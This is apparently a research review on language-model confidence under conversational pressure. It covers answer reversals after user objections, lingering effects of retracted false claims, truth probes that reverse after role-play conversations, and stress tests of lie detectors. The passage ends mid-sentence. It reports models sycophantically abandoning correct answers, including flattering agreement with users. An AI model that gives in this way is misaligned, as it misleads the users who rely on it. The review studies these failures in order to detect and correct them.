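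Even without a named speaker, the lines arrive with a request to answer again, so a model may take them as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Hu and Qu partly address this by presenting the answer as the contents of a corrupted log, which gave a rate of 67.7%, but somebody still chose to show the log. Their questions also all have correct answers, so any case of following others could be an attempt to get the answer right. Psychologists call this informational conformity, and distinguish it from normative conformity, which is going along with a group to be accepted or to avoid conflict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) looks for the normative kind in decisions that have no correct answer, so other people's choices cannot be evidence of one.

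## Confidence after a user argues back

Language models often change an answer when the user objects to it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after the user asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. If models became less confident when they changed an answer, a fact-checker could still catch the new mistakes. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence falls in these cases.

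### One objection

The first message is a question from TriviaQA, SciQ or Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), which the model has to answer in one to four words. The second message is one of eight objections, picked at random. They range from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." One says that most people would disagree, and another suggests a different answer, but none offers evidence. The researchers objected to right and wrong answers alike, so by Bayes' rule the objection should not have changed the model's confidence. Real users presumably object more often to wrong answers, which would justify some loss of confidence.

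Zhang, Li and colleagues calculate ECE separately at each turn T and call the result ECE@T. If the model has changed its answer, they use the accuracy and confidence of the new one. Pooling the turns can hide poor calibration at a particular turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of token confidence was 0.064 at the first turn and 0.264 at the second, but only 0.094 over all turns.

That rise of 0.200 was the largest for this model. The researchers report rises of 0.142 on SciQ and 0.103 on Natural Questions, although their table implies 0.109 for Natural Questions. Llama changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These figures come from the best calibrated of five random seeds, so a typical run may be worse.

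In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, its answer changed from right to wrong, so a rise in confidence doesn't guarantee that the model was right to change its answer. The researchers give no matching figure for conversations where confidence fell, so we can't tell whether right-to-wrong changes are more or less common when confidence rises than when it falls.

The table shows ECE before and after the objection for three models and three kinds of confidence.

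| Model | Questions | Token confidence | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.229 → 0.325 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 0.073 → 0.216 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.182 → 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.241 → 0.350 | 0.417 → 0.511 | 0.328 → 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.314 → 0.383 |
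| Qwen2.5 7B | SciQ | 0.121 → 0.242 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.179 → 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.341 → 0.495 | 0.339 → 0.458 | 0.405 → 0.563 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.257 → 0.274 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SciQ | 0.150 → 0.211 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.147 → 0.194 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 0.224 → 0.262 | 0.481 → 0.474 | 0.444 → 0.436 |

After the objection, ECE rose by an average of 0.108 for token confidence, 0.107 for stated confidence and 0.063 for P(True) across the nine rows. P(True) changed least but was poorly calibrated to begin with. Token confidence still had the lowest average ECE, at 0.281.

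Several of Gemma's changes were small, and two of its errors started very high and fell slightly. This is probably because Gemma gives in less often. It also had the lowest rate of harmful revisions among the six models in Hu and Qu's test with unsourced answers.

### The same answer without the conversation

ECE can rise even if confidence stays the same. A model whose mean confidence remains at 0.70 while its accuracy drops from 70% to 50% has an ECE of at least 0.20. The increases in the table could therefore come entirely from the new wrong answers.

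Another comparison in the same paper shows that they don't. The researchers computed the token confidence of answers from later turns given only the original question. These are the results for the second turn, apparently on TriviaQA. The last column is for MTCal, a trained method described below.

| Model | After the whole conversation | After the question alone | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
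| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.334 | 0.247 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.155 | 0.103 | 0.09 to 0.10 |

The first two columns cover the same answers, with the same accuracy, so the conversation must have distorted Llama's confidence in them. When scored after the question alone, second-turn answers differed from first-turn answers by only about 0.01 in ECE for all three models. Kim and Kang found the same effect with single questions, where the text before an answer changed its token confidence. This suggests that scoring an answer after the question alone could correct the distortion without training, provided that the answer doesn't depend on anything said in the conversation.

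### Correcting for the objection

MTCal is a small neural network that reads the language model's activations and outputs a confidence. To train it, Zhang, Li and colleagues collect conversations in which they know whether each answer is right. They sort the answers at each turn into bins by token confidence, calculate each bin's accuracy, and train the network to output that accuracy, leaving the language model unchanged. For example, if second-turn answers with a token confidence of about 0.9 are right 55% of the time, their target is 0.55.

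With 800 training questions from each set, MTCal had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 at the second turn for every model and set of questions. A version trained on bins that pooled all the turns did worse, with an ECE of 0.12 to 0.21. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning how accurate answers are after an objection.

It is less clear whether MTCal ranks answers better, since the researchers do not report AUROC. The Brier score improved from 0.222 to 0.200 for Llama on TriviaQA. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25.

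In one example, the model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gives this answer a confidence of 0.65. The model repeats the answer after each of two objections, and confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model finally switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, confidence drops to 0.44. The rise makes sense if models keep right answers more often than wrong ones when a user objects.

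MTCal needs labelled conversations like those it will be used on. When the researchers trained it on TriviaQA and tested Llama on the other two datasets, its performance dropped only a little, but the user still picked from the same eight objections. If real users objected mainly to wrong answers, or brought evidence, the share of answers that are right after an objection would change, and the learned correction would no longer fit. The method also needs the model's activations, which companies do not provide for closed models.

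Adjusting confidence for what the user has said is an older idea. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, extended Platt scaling with separate constants for four situations: the user suggests no answer, suggests one, suggests one and claims to be about 20% sure, or does so and claims to be about 80% sure. For situation k, their formula is

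log-odds that the answer is right = (a + aₖ) × model's score + b + bₖ.

They measured how much of the variation in correctness each method explained. On difficult test questions, their method explained 13.1% when every suggestion was right, compared with 2.0% for ordinary Platt scaling. When a quarter of the suggestions were right, the figures were 4.9% and 4.7%. They also had models predict how unfinished conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. With token probabilities, their method explained 5.0% of the variation when users who claimed to be 80% sure were right 80% of the time, and only 0.2% when users were right half the time whatever they claimed. The adjustment therefore helps most when the user's confidence is informative.

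Sicilia and colleagues also found that suggestions seldom made the Brier score worse, which seems to conflict with the results on objections. But they refitted the scaling on data that included suggestions, so the scaling could correct for a change in overall confidence. Rescaling may not be enough for a model that training has made sycophantic. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), the sycophantic model needed the largest correction of the three compared and still had systematic errors afterward.

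### When confidence ought to rise

An objection without evidence should not change a model's confidence, but a useful clue should usually raise it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* with two guessing games, one about objects and the other about cities. One model knew the answer and gave hints, while another guessed and said whether other answers were still possible. A game ended when the guess was right and the guesser thought no other answer fitted. In one game, the hints were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in the southeast of the continent, and the answer was Bogor in Indonesia. The researchers then replayed 449 finished games to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, which had to guess after every hint. They also used two sets of quiz questions whose clues become more specific.

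The first criterion is calibration at each stage of the game. The researchers divide each guess's turn number by the length of the game, group guesses at similar stages, and average the gaps between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence. This is more lenient than ordinary ECE because overconfident and underconfident guesses at the same stage cancel out.

The second criterion is that confidence should increase as hints accumulate. Kendall's τ measures this across all pairs of turns in a game. It is the share of pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence minus the share in which it has lower confidence, so 1 means confidence always rises and 0 means no trend. Even an ideal guesser would not always score 1. If the best candidate has a probability of 60% and four others have 10% each, a hint that rules out the first leaves four candidates at 25%, so confidence in the best guess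 should fall from 60% to 25%.

Most methods did badly on both criteria. The researchers therefore propose P(Sufficient), the probability the model gives to the statement that the hints so far are enough to conclude that its guess is the answer. For Llama 70B on cities, where 19% of guesses were right, the results were:

| Confidence | Calibration error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 |
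| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 |

P(Sufficient) doesn't always have a lower error than P(True). For Qwen 72B on objects, its error was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.42 of P(True). P(Sufficient) also measures whether the hints are sufficient, which is different from whether the answer is correct. A lucky guess can be right when the hints are insufficient, so a low P(Sufficient) will match accuracy best in games where most guesses are wrong.

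Confidence could also rise just because the conversation gets longer. To check, the researchers replaced the latest hint with an empty one, such as the fact that the city contains buildings. The table shows how mean confidence in the city game changed after the empty hint and after the real one.

| Model | P(True), empty | P(True), real | Stated, empty | Stated, real | P(Sufficient), empty | P(Sufficient), real |
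|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.13 | −0.11 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.15 | +0.29 | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

P(True) rose by 0.14 on average after a real hint and 0.06 after an empty one. In Llama 8B, the empty hint had at least as large an effect as the real one. But models don't generally grow more confident with every turn, since P(True) fell by 0.04 on average after empty hints in the object game.

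P(Sufficient) often fell after an empty hint, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues count in its favour. That seems too generous, because learning that a city contains buildings can't make the earlier hints less sufficient. A drop of 0.21 is therefore an error in the other direction. For Qwen 72B, the real hint lowered P(Sufficient) as much as the empty one did.

The form of the hints also had a large effect on confidence, even when the information was practically the same. When the researchers condensed the hints into a short summary in a single prompt, accuracy hardly changed, but mean P(True) for Llama 8B on cities fell from 0.81 to 0.52, and P(Sufficient) for Qwen 7B on objects fell from 0.63 to 0.13.

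### Taking a false claim back

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tests whether a model returns to its original probabilities after a user argues for a wrong answer and then withdraws it. The study uses seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The user first says the answer "might be" a particular wrong option, then is "pretty sure" of it, and finally insists that it is "definitely" right. The model answers each time. The user then asks it to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge.

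The models gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.10 before the argument and 0.40 after being asked to ignore it. The results varied widely. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.93 under pressure and fell back to 0.11 after the request. For Mistral 7B on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.09 to 0.92 and fell only to 0.75.

Shnaidman then compared several ways to undo the damage. A model counted as restored on a set of questions if the wrong option's probability was within 0.025 of its original value, accuracy was at most one point lower, and three similar conditions held. Seven models and two sets of questions made 14 cases.

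| Remedy | Cases restored |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claims | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns against unsupported claims | 2 |
| Model is told to verify the answer first | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Restated question, with user claims excluded, replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Conversation deleted | 14 |

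The contrast between deleting the claims and asking the model to ignore them is striking but somewhat overstated. One form of deletion leaves exactly the prompt that the model saw before the argument, so it was bound to succeed. The criterion also treats a change in either direction as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B failed on TruthfulQA after being asked to ignore the claims because the wrong option ended up less probable than at the start.

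In five cases with large effects, the wrong option's probability was 0.46 above its original value with the full conversation and still 0.28 above it when only the mildest of the three claims was left. It returned to normal only when all three were removed.

A conversation of the same length without the false claims had no such effect, so length was not the cause. A single remark that some people mention the wrong option raised that option's probability by 0.16, about half the effect of the full argument, even after a request to ignore what came before. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that an answer can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Because the full argument also contains the model's own wrong answers, the experiment can't separate the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself, as Shnaidman acknowledges.

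### What happens after the model has given in

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested only facts the models knew, keeping questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They argued for a false answer for up to four turns, until the model accepted it, then saved the conversation and continued it in several ways. The final message always told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The table shows how many answers were then right.

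| What remained of the conversation | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
| The question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| The question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

The damage therefore does not always last. Llama did much worse with the full conversation, but the other two models usually recovered even when nothing was deleted. The difference between the full conversation and the neutral reply was statistically significant only for Llama.

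Larger models from 2025 and 2026 also accepted the false answer less often. Six of them, from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, did so on 4% to 22% of the questions they could answer correctly, compared with 96% for Llama 3.2 3B. In the 87 cases where the six models accepted the false answer, they later answered correctly 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

These results look better than Shnaidman's partly because the questions were easier for the models. They also measure how often models answer correctly, and a model can return to the right answer while still giving the false one more probability than it did before the user argued back.

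The wording of the argument also affects how often a model gives in. Dutta and colleagues tried twelve other ways of asserting the false answer, including "I might be misremembering, but I think the answer is...". On average, these succeeded 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the researchers' standard contradiction, depending on the model.

In a test of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, stated confidence was at least 0.8 for 123 of the 124 false answers that the models gave under pressure, so it gave almost no warning that those answers were false. Token probabilities changed much more. Before the argument, Llama's log probability per token was 3.7 higher for the right answer than for false ones. It was 4.2 lower when the model gave in, 1.1 higher when the researchers asked again in the same conversation, and 3.5 higher when they asked in a new one.

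### Evidence and genuine corrections

Deleting the conversation can raise accuracy, but so can adding evidence. When Shnaidman left the argument in place and added a passage marked as trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. The passage came from the answer key, so this is close to telling the model the answer, but it shows that a model can still use good information after an earlier argument.

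Whether the model uses that information seems to depend on what comes with it. Dutta and colleagues tested three small models that had already given in once. Only 24 of 115 answers were right when the models saw a false correction and a reliable passage contradicting it, compared with 108 of 115 when they saw a true correction and no evidence. The models mostly followed whatever the correction asserted. Shnaidman, by contrast, prompted models to use the passage and not to rely on the user's claims.

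Deleting what the user said can also remove valid corrections. When a model changed its answer during a conversation, Dutta and colleagues tested a policy of asking the question again in two new conversations, in different words, and accepting the result only if both answers agreed. This reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on another 200 questions, where the user had rightly corrected the model, the number of right answers fell from 163 to zero. Shnaidman's neutral summary would have the same drawback, since it includes the fact that some answer options were discussed but leaves out everything the user said about them.

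## Whether reading the model's internal state avoids the problem

The form of an exchange can distort both the words a model writes and the probabilities of those words. A model's activations might hold a cleaner record of what is true, which a fact-checker could read directly. (MTCal also reads activations, but to correct confidence after an objection.)

Some evidence suggests that reading a model's internal state could help. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a growing body of research finds that models represent a simple kind of truth internally, and that their outputs sometimes contradict it. "Truth" here means consistency with most of the training data, so a popular misconception might also be represented as true. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, models' internal estimates were more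 accurate than the ones they stated.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from a model's activations. To build one for factuality, researchers:

1. collect yes/no questions with known answers
2. put each question in the user's turn and "Yes" in the assistant's, then repeat this with "No"
3. record the activations at the answer word in one of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text
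4. label the activations "factual" if the answer is right and "non-factual" if it is wrong
5. fit a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum separates the two labels
6. test the weights on questions they held back.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the result as

probability of "factual" = 1 / (1 + e^−score), where score = w · (h − μ).

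In this formula, h is the activations, μ is their average over the training examples, and w is the weights. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1. For "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the activations might be 2.0 and 0.5 at "Yes" and 0.5 and 1.0 at "No". The scores are +2 for "Yes" and −1.5 for "No", which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18.

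A high score from the probe means the activations resemble those of right answers in the training examples more than those of wrong ones. If "yes" is right for half the questions, the probe can't succeed just by detecting the answer word, but it can use anything else that the right answers have in common. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from some early layers ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on statements both with and without "not".

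### Factuality scores during a conversation

A study from January 2026 tested whether such a probe keeps working as a conversation develops, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the researchers subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences to get a margin. The Canberra question contributes 3.5. If a conversation added 3 to both scores, the margin would stay the same, so a level shift can't make it negative. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

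The researchers first used a prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and the model then gives two false answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. A probe trained on plain questions gave reversed scores after this prompt. It might have learned to identify the appropriate answer, which is normally also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions for the main experiments, still labelled by the facts.

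They then gave Gemma two conversations it had not produced, presenting the assistant's turns as its own. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At various points in the conversations, they asked generic factual questions and questions about the conversation's subject, and scored both possible answers to each.

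The scores for generic questions stayed roughly stable. For questions about the subject, the margins became negative in both conversations, so factual answers scored as non-factual and non-factual answers scored as factual. The model's own answers changed too, as the table of accuracies shows.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
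|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The answers about chakras went from mostly right to all wrong, and the probe's output reversed with them, so a fact-checker using the probe to catch the model's errors would have had no warning. The consciousness results are harder to interpret, because it is debatable whether a question like "Do you experience qualia?" has an established answer.

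Replaying a prewritten conversation is artificial, so the researchers also had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, changing the user's messages only where the new replies required it. The scores reversed in a similar way.

Other controls show that the subject matter alone does not cause the reversal. The scores hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested one changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

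The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest may be worse at following one. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but couldn't repeat the longer tests because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

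A later correction helped only partly. The researchers ended the chakra conversation with a user message that said the model was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, followed by a reply criticising the earlier ones. The scores on chakra questions moved substantially towards the facts, but the margin did not rise back above chance. Shnaidman found the same with answer probabilities, which often stayed distorted after the user withdrew a false claim.

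### What a reversed score means

The model might have come to believe the claims about chakras. It might instead represent what is true for the character it is playing. Or the probe might measure something that usually correlates with truth, rather than truth itself.

The last possibility is a common problem. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains that if the true answer and the expected answer coincide in every training example, the examples can't show which one a probe measures. In the experiments, probes trained only on such examples often ranked false answers above true ones when the true and expected answers differed. Probes trained on both kinds of examples ranked them correctly.

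von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes for several such confusions. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, above "[11]". For Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on this test, most of them below 0.2. They seem to have learned to recognise obedience to instructions. The exception was a probe that tended to rank truth backwards elsewhere.

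Probes can also fail when a model changes its answer to agree with a user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on answers that Llama 3.3 70B had changed to agree with a supposed expert and on answers it had kept. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study did well, so the model's internal state did contain the information needed to separate them.

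The chakra result is hard to explain as the probe confusing truth with obedience, since the opposite-day examples trained it to track the facts even when the prompt demanded false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe similarly, adding questions that the model had been instructed to answer wrongly. They tested it on three models, including Gemma 3 27B, playing characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.976 for Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.90 for the other two models.

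Probes trained in similar ways kept tracking the facts when a short prompt assigned a role, but not during a longer conversation. The studies also used different questions and read activations at different points, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models reliably answered correctly without a role. It would be useful to test their probe on the replayed conversations. If it still tracked the facts, the original probe was probably measuring something other than the facts. That explanation would be less likely if their probe also reversed, though other confusions could remain.

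The January study favours the role-playing explanation. The argument between two models supports this explanation, because a belief in the ordinary sense would not switch with every message. The weak effect of openly fictional stories is also consistent with it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the internal representation of traits such as assertiveness also depends on the character the model is playing, which affects how well probes work.

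One can tell whether a model is playing a role or has changed its belief by checking whether it stands by the claim and reasons from it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this with historical characters such as Darwin, using claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Two taught the model to play the characters. The third used harmful examples that made the model misbehave broadly, and they tested it on false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

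| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on example replies, like prompting alone, changed what the model said but had little effect on its probe scores. After training on harmful examples or the deeper character training, the model often defended false claims and drew conclusions from them, and its probe scores rose more. The character training led to at least as much defending as the harmful examples but a much smaller rise in probe scores, so the scores don't always match how much the model defends a claim. A probe score alone is also ambiguous. The old beliefs scored 0.43, nearly halfway to true, after training on example replies, but most of that score was there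 before the training.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader criterion. If a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different prompts. After the chakra conversation, one could ask the model for a medical recommendation, a bet and an encyclopedia entry. Endorsing chakras in all three would suggest that its belief had changed, while endorsing them only in character would suggest that it was playing a role.

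### Whether a belief survives added premises

A conversation changes many things at once, so a simpler test is to add one premise and see whether the probe still classifies a statement as true. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a premise can shift a probe's assessment. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this shift into a score for each belief.

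They trained a probe with three outcomes, "true", "false" and "neither". The examples of "neither" are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable outcome. The lowest probability of "true" among a model's beliefs becomes its threshold, t. The researchers then take each belief P, combine it with every other statement x that the model does not classify as false, and apply a second probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is

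γ(P) = (number of x for which the probability of "Given x, P" is above t) / (number of x).

If a belief stays above the threshold with 880 of 1,000 premises, its stability is 0.88. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stabilities was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The probability of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with medians between 39% and 47%.

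Low stability doesn't necessarily mean that a belief is fragile. Most of the premises are irrelevant to the belief. For example, Surat being in India is no evidence about whether Oslo is in Norway, so adding that premise should not change the probability. The researchers also trained the second probe to give "Given x, P" the same label as P unless x is false. When an irrelevant premise pushes a true belief below the threshold, the cause could be a probe error or a reaction to the extra text. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could come from the statements or the shared method. Stability, like consistency, doesn't guarantee accuracy.

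The researchers therefore tested whether stability predicts how models react when a user objects. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, asked the model whether each was true, and objected three times without giving evidence, using messages such as "I'm not convinced." After each objection, they measured how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved. It moved more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. The measure counts increases and decreases alike, so it doesn't show that models abandon the less stable beliefs more often.

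## Using confidence to decide which answers to trust

A fact-checking system can accept every verdict whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Suppose a newsroom tests such a system on 1,000 verdicts, of which 700 are right. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 500 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted verdicts are right, and a person checks the other 450. Then somebody rewords the prompt, and the verdicts stay the same but confidence rises on many of them. The same threshold now accepts 650 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones, so only 76% of the accepted verdicts are right. The newsroom may not notice the drop in accuracy, because what it mostly sees is that people have only 150 verdicts left to check.

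### When a new threshold repairs the damage

The newsroom can't tell from the new counts whether the rewording caused a level shift or an order change, because a lower threshold under the old prompt would also have let in more right and more wrong verdicts. To find out, it has to try higher thresholds on verdicts it already knows to be right or wrong. Here are two invented outcomes.

| Threshold, new wording | After a level shift | After an order change |
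|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 650 right, 200 wrong (76%) | 650 right, 200 wrong (76%) |
| 0.92 | 500 right, 50 wrong (91%) | 500 right, 130 wrong (79%) |
| 0.98 | 350 right, 20 wrong (95%) | 250 right, 60 wrong (81%) |

In the middle column, the new wording added 1 to the log-odds of every confidence, which turns 0.80 into 0.92. A threshold of 0.92 therefore accepts the same 550 verdicts as before. In the last column, the new wording raised the confidence of many wrong verdicts above that of right ones, and no threshold in the table restores the original 91%. A stricter threshold mostly sends more right verdicts to a person.

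If the newsroom assumed a level shift, it could pick a new threshold without an answer key by raising the threshold until the system accepted 550 verdicts again. But after an order change, about one in five of those verdicts would still be wrong.

Xia and colleagues give an example of a correction that changes only the level of the confidence scores. On PopQA, one of their question sets, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of token confidence from 0.39 to 0.28 and left AUROC at 0.84. For any one model, a threshold rescaled in the same way would accept the same answers as before. The scaling also raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, probably because it narrowed the spread of the scores, so those two measures are hard to compare between scores with different spreads. Xia and colleagues recommend prioritizing robustness in question-answering products,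 so that rewording doesn't change which questions the system declines, and sensitivity in systems that pass doubtful answers to a stronger model.

A threshold also can't separate answers that have the same score. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, measured the P(True) of Qwen3 8B on its answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. A third of the pairs of answers had identical scores, many of them at the top of the scale. Any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the newsroom would accept at least 72 of its 300 wrong answers.

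### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that a model often accepts a claim it has little information about just because the claim is in the prompt. For example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and the same to the claim that he was born in 1990. In their TriviaQA test, the total confidence that Qwen3 8B assigned to competing answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong.

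Their method, DINCO, has the model produce rival answers and rate each in a separate request. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, confidence in the answer + weighted confidence in its rivals).

With the two birth years, this gives 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50. The weights prevent double counting and are based on a separate model's judgments of whether one claim implies or contradicts another. If "1990" and "the year 1990" are both rivals, each counts half. A rival such as "the 1980s" hardly counts because it doesn't contradict 1980. Without these weights, the adjusted score's ECE for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the 0.240 for plain P(True).

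DINCO then averages the adjusted score with the share of newly sampled answers that match the original. If two of five new answers were 1980, the final confidence would be (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The researchers used five rival answers and five new answers, which took about ten requests per answer checked.

| Model and task | P(True): ECE, AUROC | Agreement alone: ECE, AUROC | DINCO: ECE, AUROC |
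|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.097, 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (hard short questions) | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.089, 0.786 |
| Qwen3 8B, claims from biographies | 0.433, 0.625 | 0.162, 0.771 | 0.076, 0.767 |

The biography test is the closest to true/false checking. Its competing claims are small alterations of the original, such as "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" for "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". On this test, DINCO was much better calibrated than agreement alone but ranked the claims no better. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's plain token confidence had an AUROC of 0.800, slightly above DINCO's, and an ECE of 0.263. A newsroom with labelled data could rescale that token confidence and might do as well as DINCO with far fewer requests. DINCO is more attractive when there are no labelled answers, but its AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell to 0.605 when the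 model's token probabilities were unavailable.

Dividing by the total confidence partly protects against changes of wording. If a new prompt raised the confidence in both birth years from 0.60 to 0.90, the adjusted confidence would still be 0.90 / 1.80 = 0.50. But if it lowered both to 0.40, the total would be 0.80, the formula would divide by 1, and the result would be 0.40. DINCO therefore corrects for a model that accepts too many statements but not for one that rejects too many, like the Qwen model that denied both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs.

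Even when the confidences total more than 1, dividing each by the total cancels a bias only if the bias multiplies them all by the same factor. Suppose the correct confidences for three competing answers are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of each. The confidences become 0.86, 0.40 and 0.23. Dividing by their total lowers the first to 0.58, which is 0.12 too low, whereas before it was 0.16 too high.

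### Comparing one statement under two introductions

*Truth in Contrast* avoids asking for a verdict at all. The method measures how probable the model finds the words of a statement after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after one that calls it false. The evidence for the statement is

evidence = (log probability after "true" − log probability after "false") / number of tokens,

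averaged over five differently worded pairs of introductions. The confidence is then

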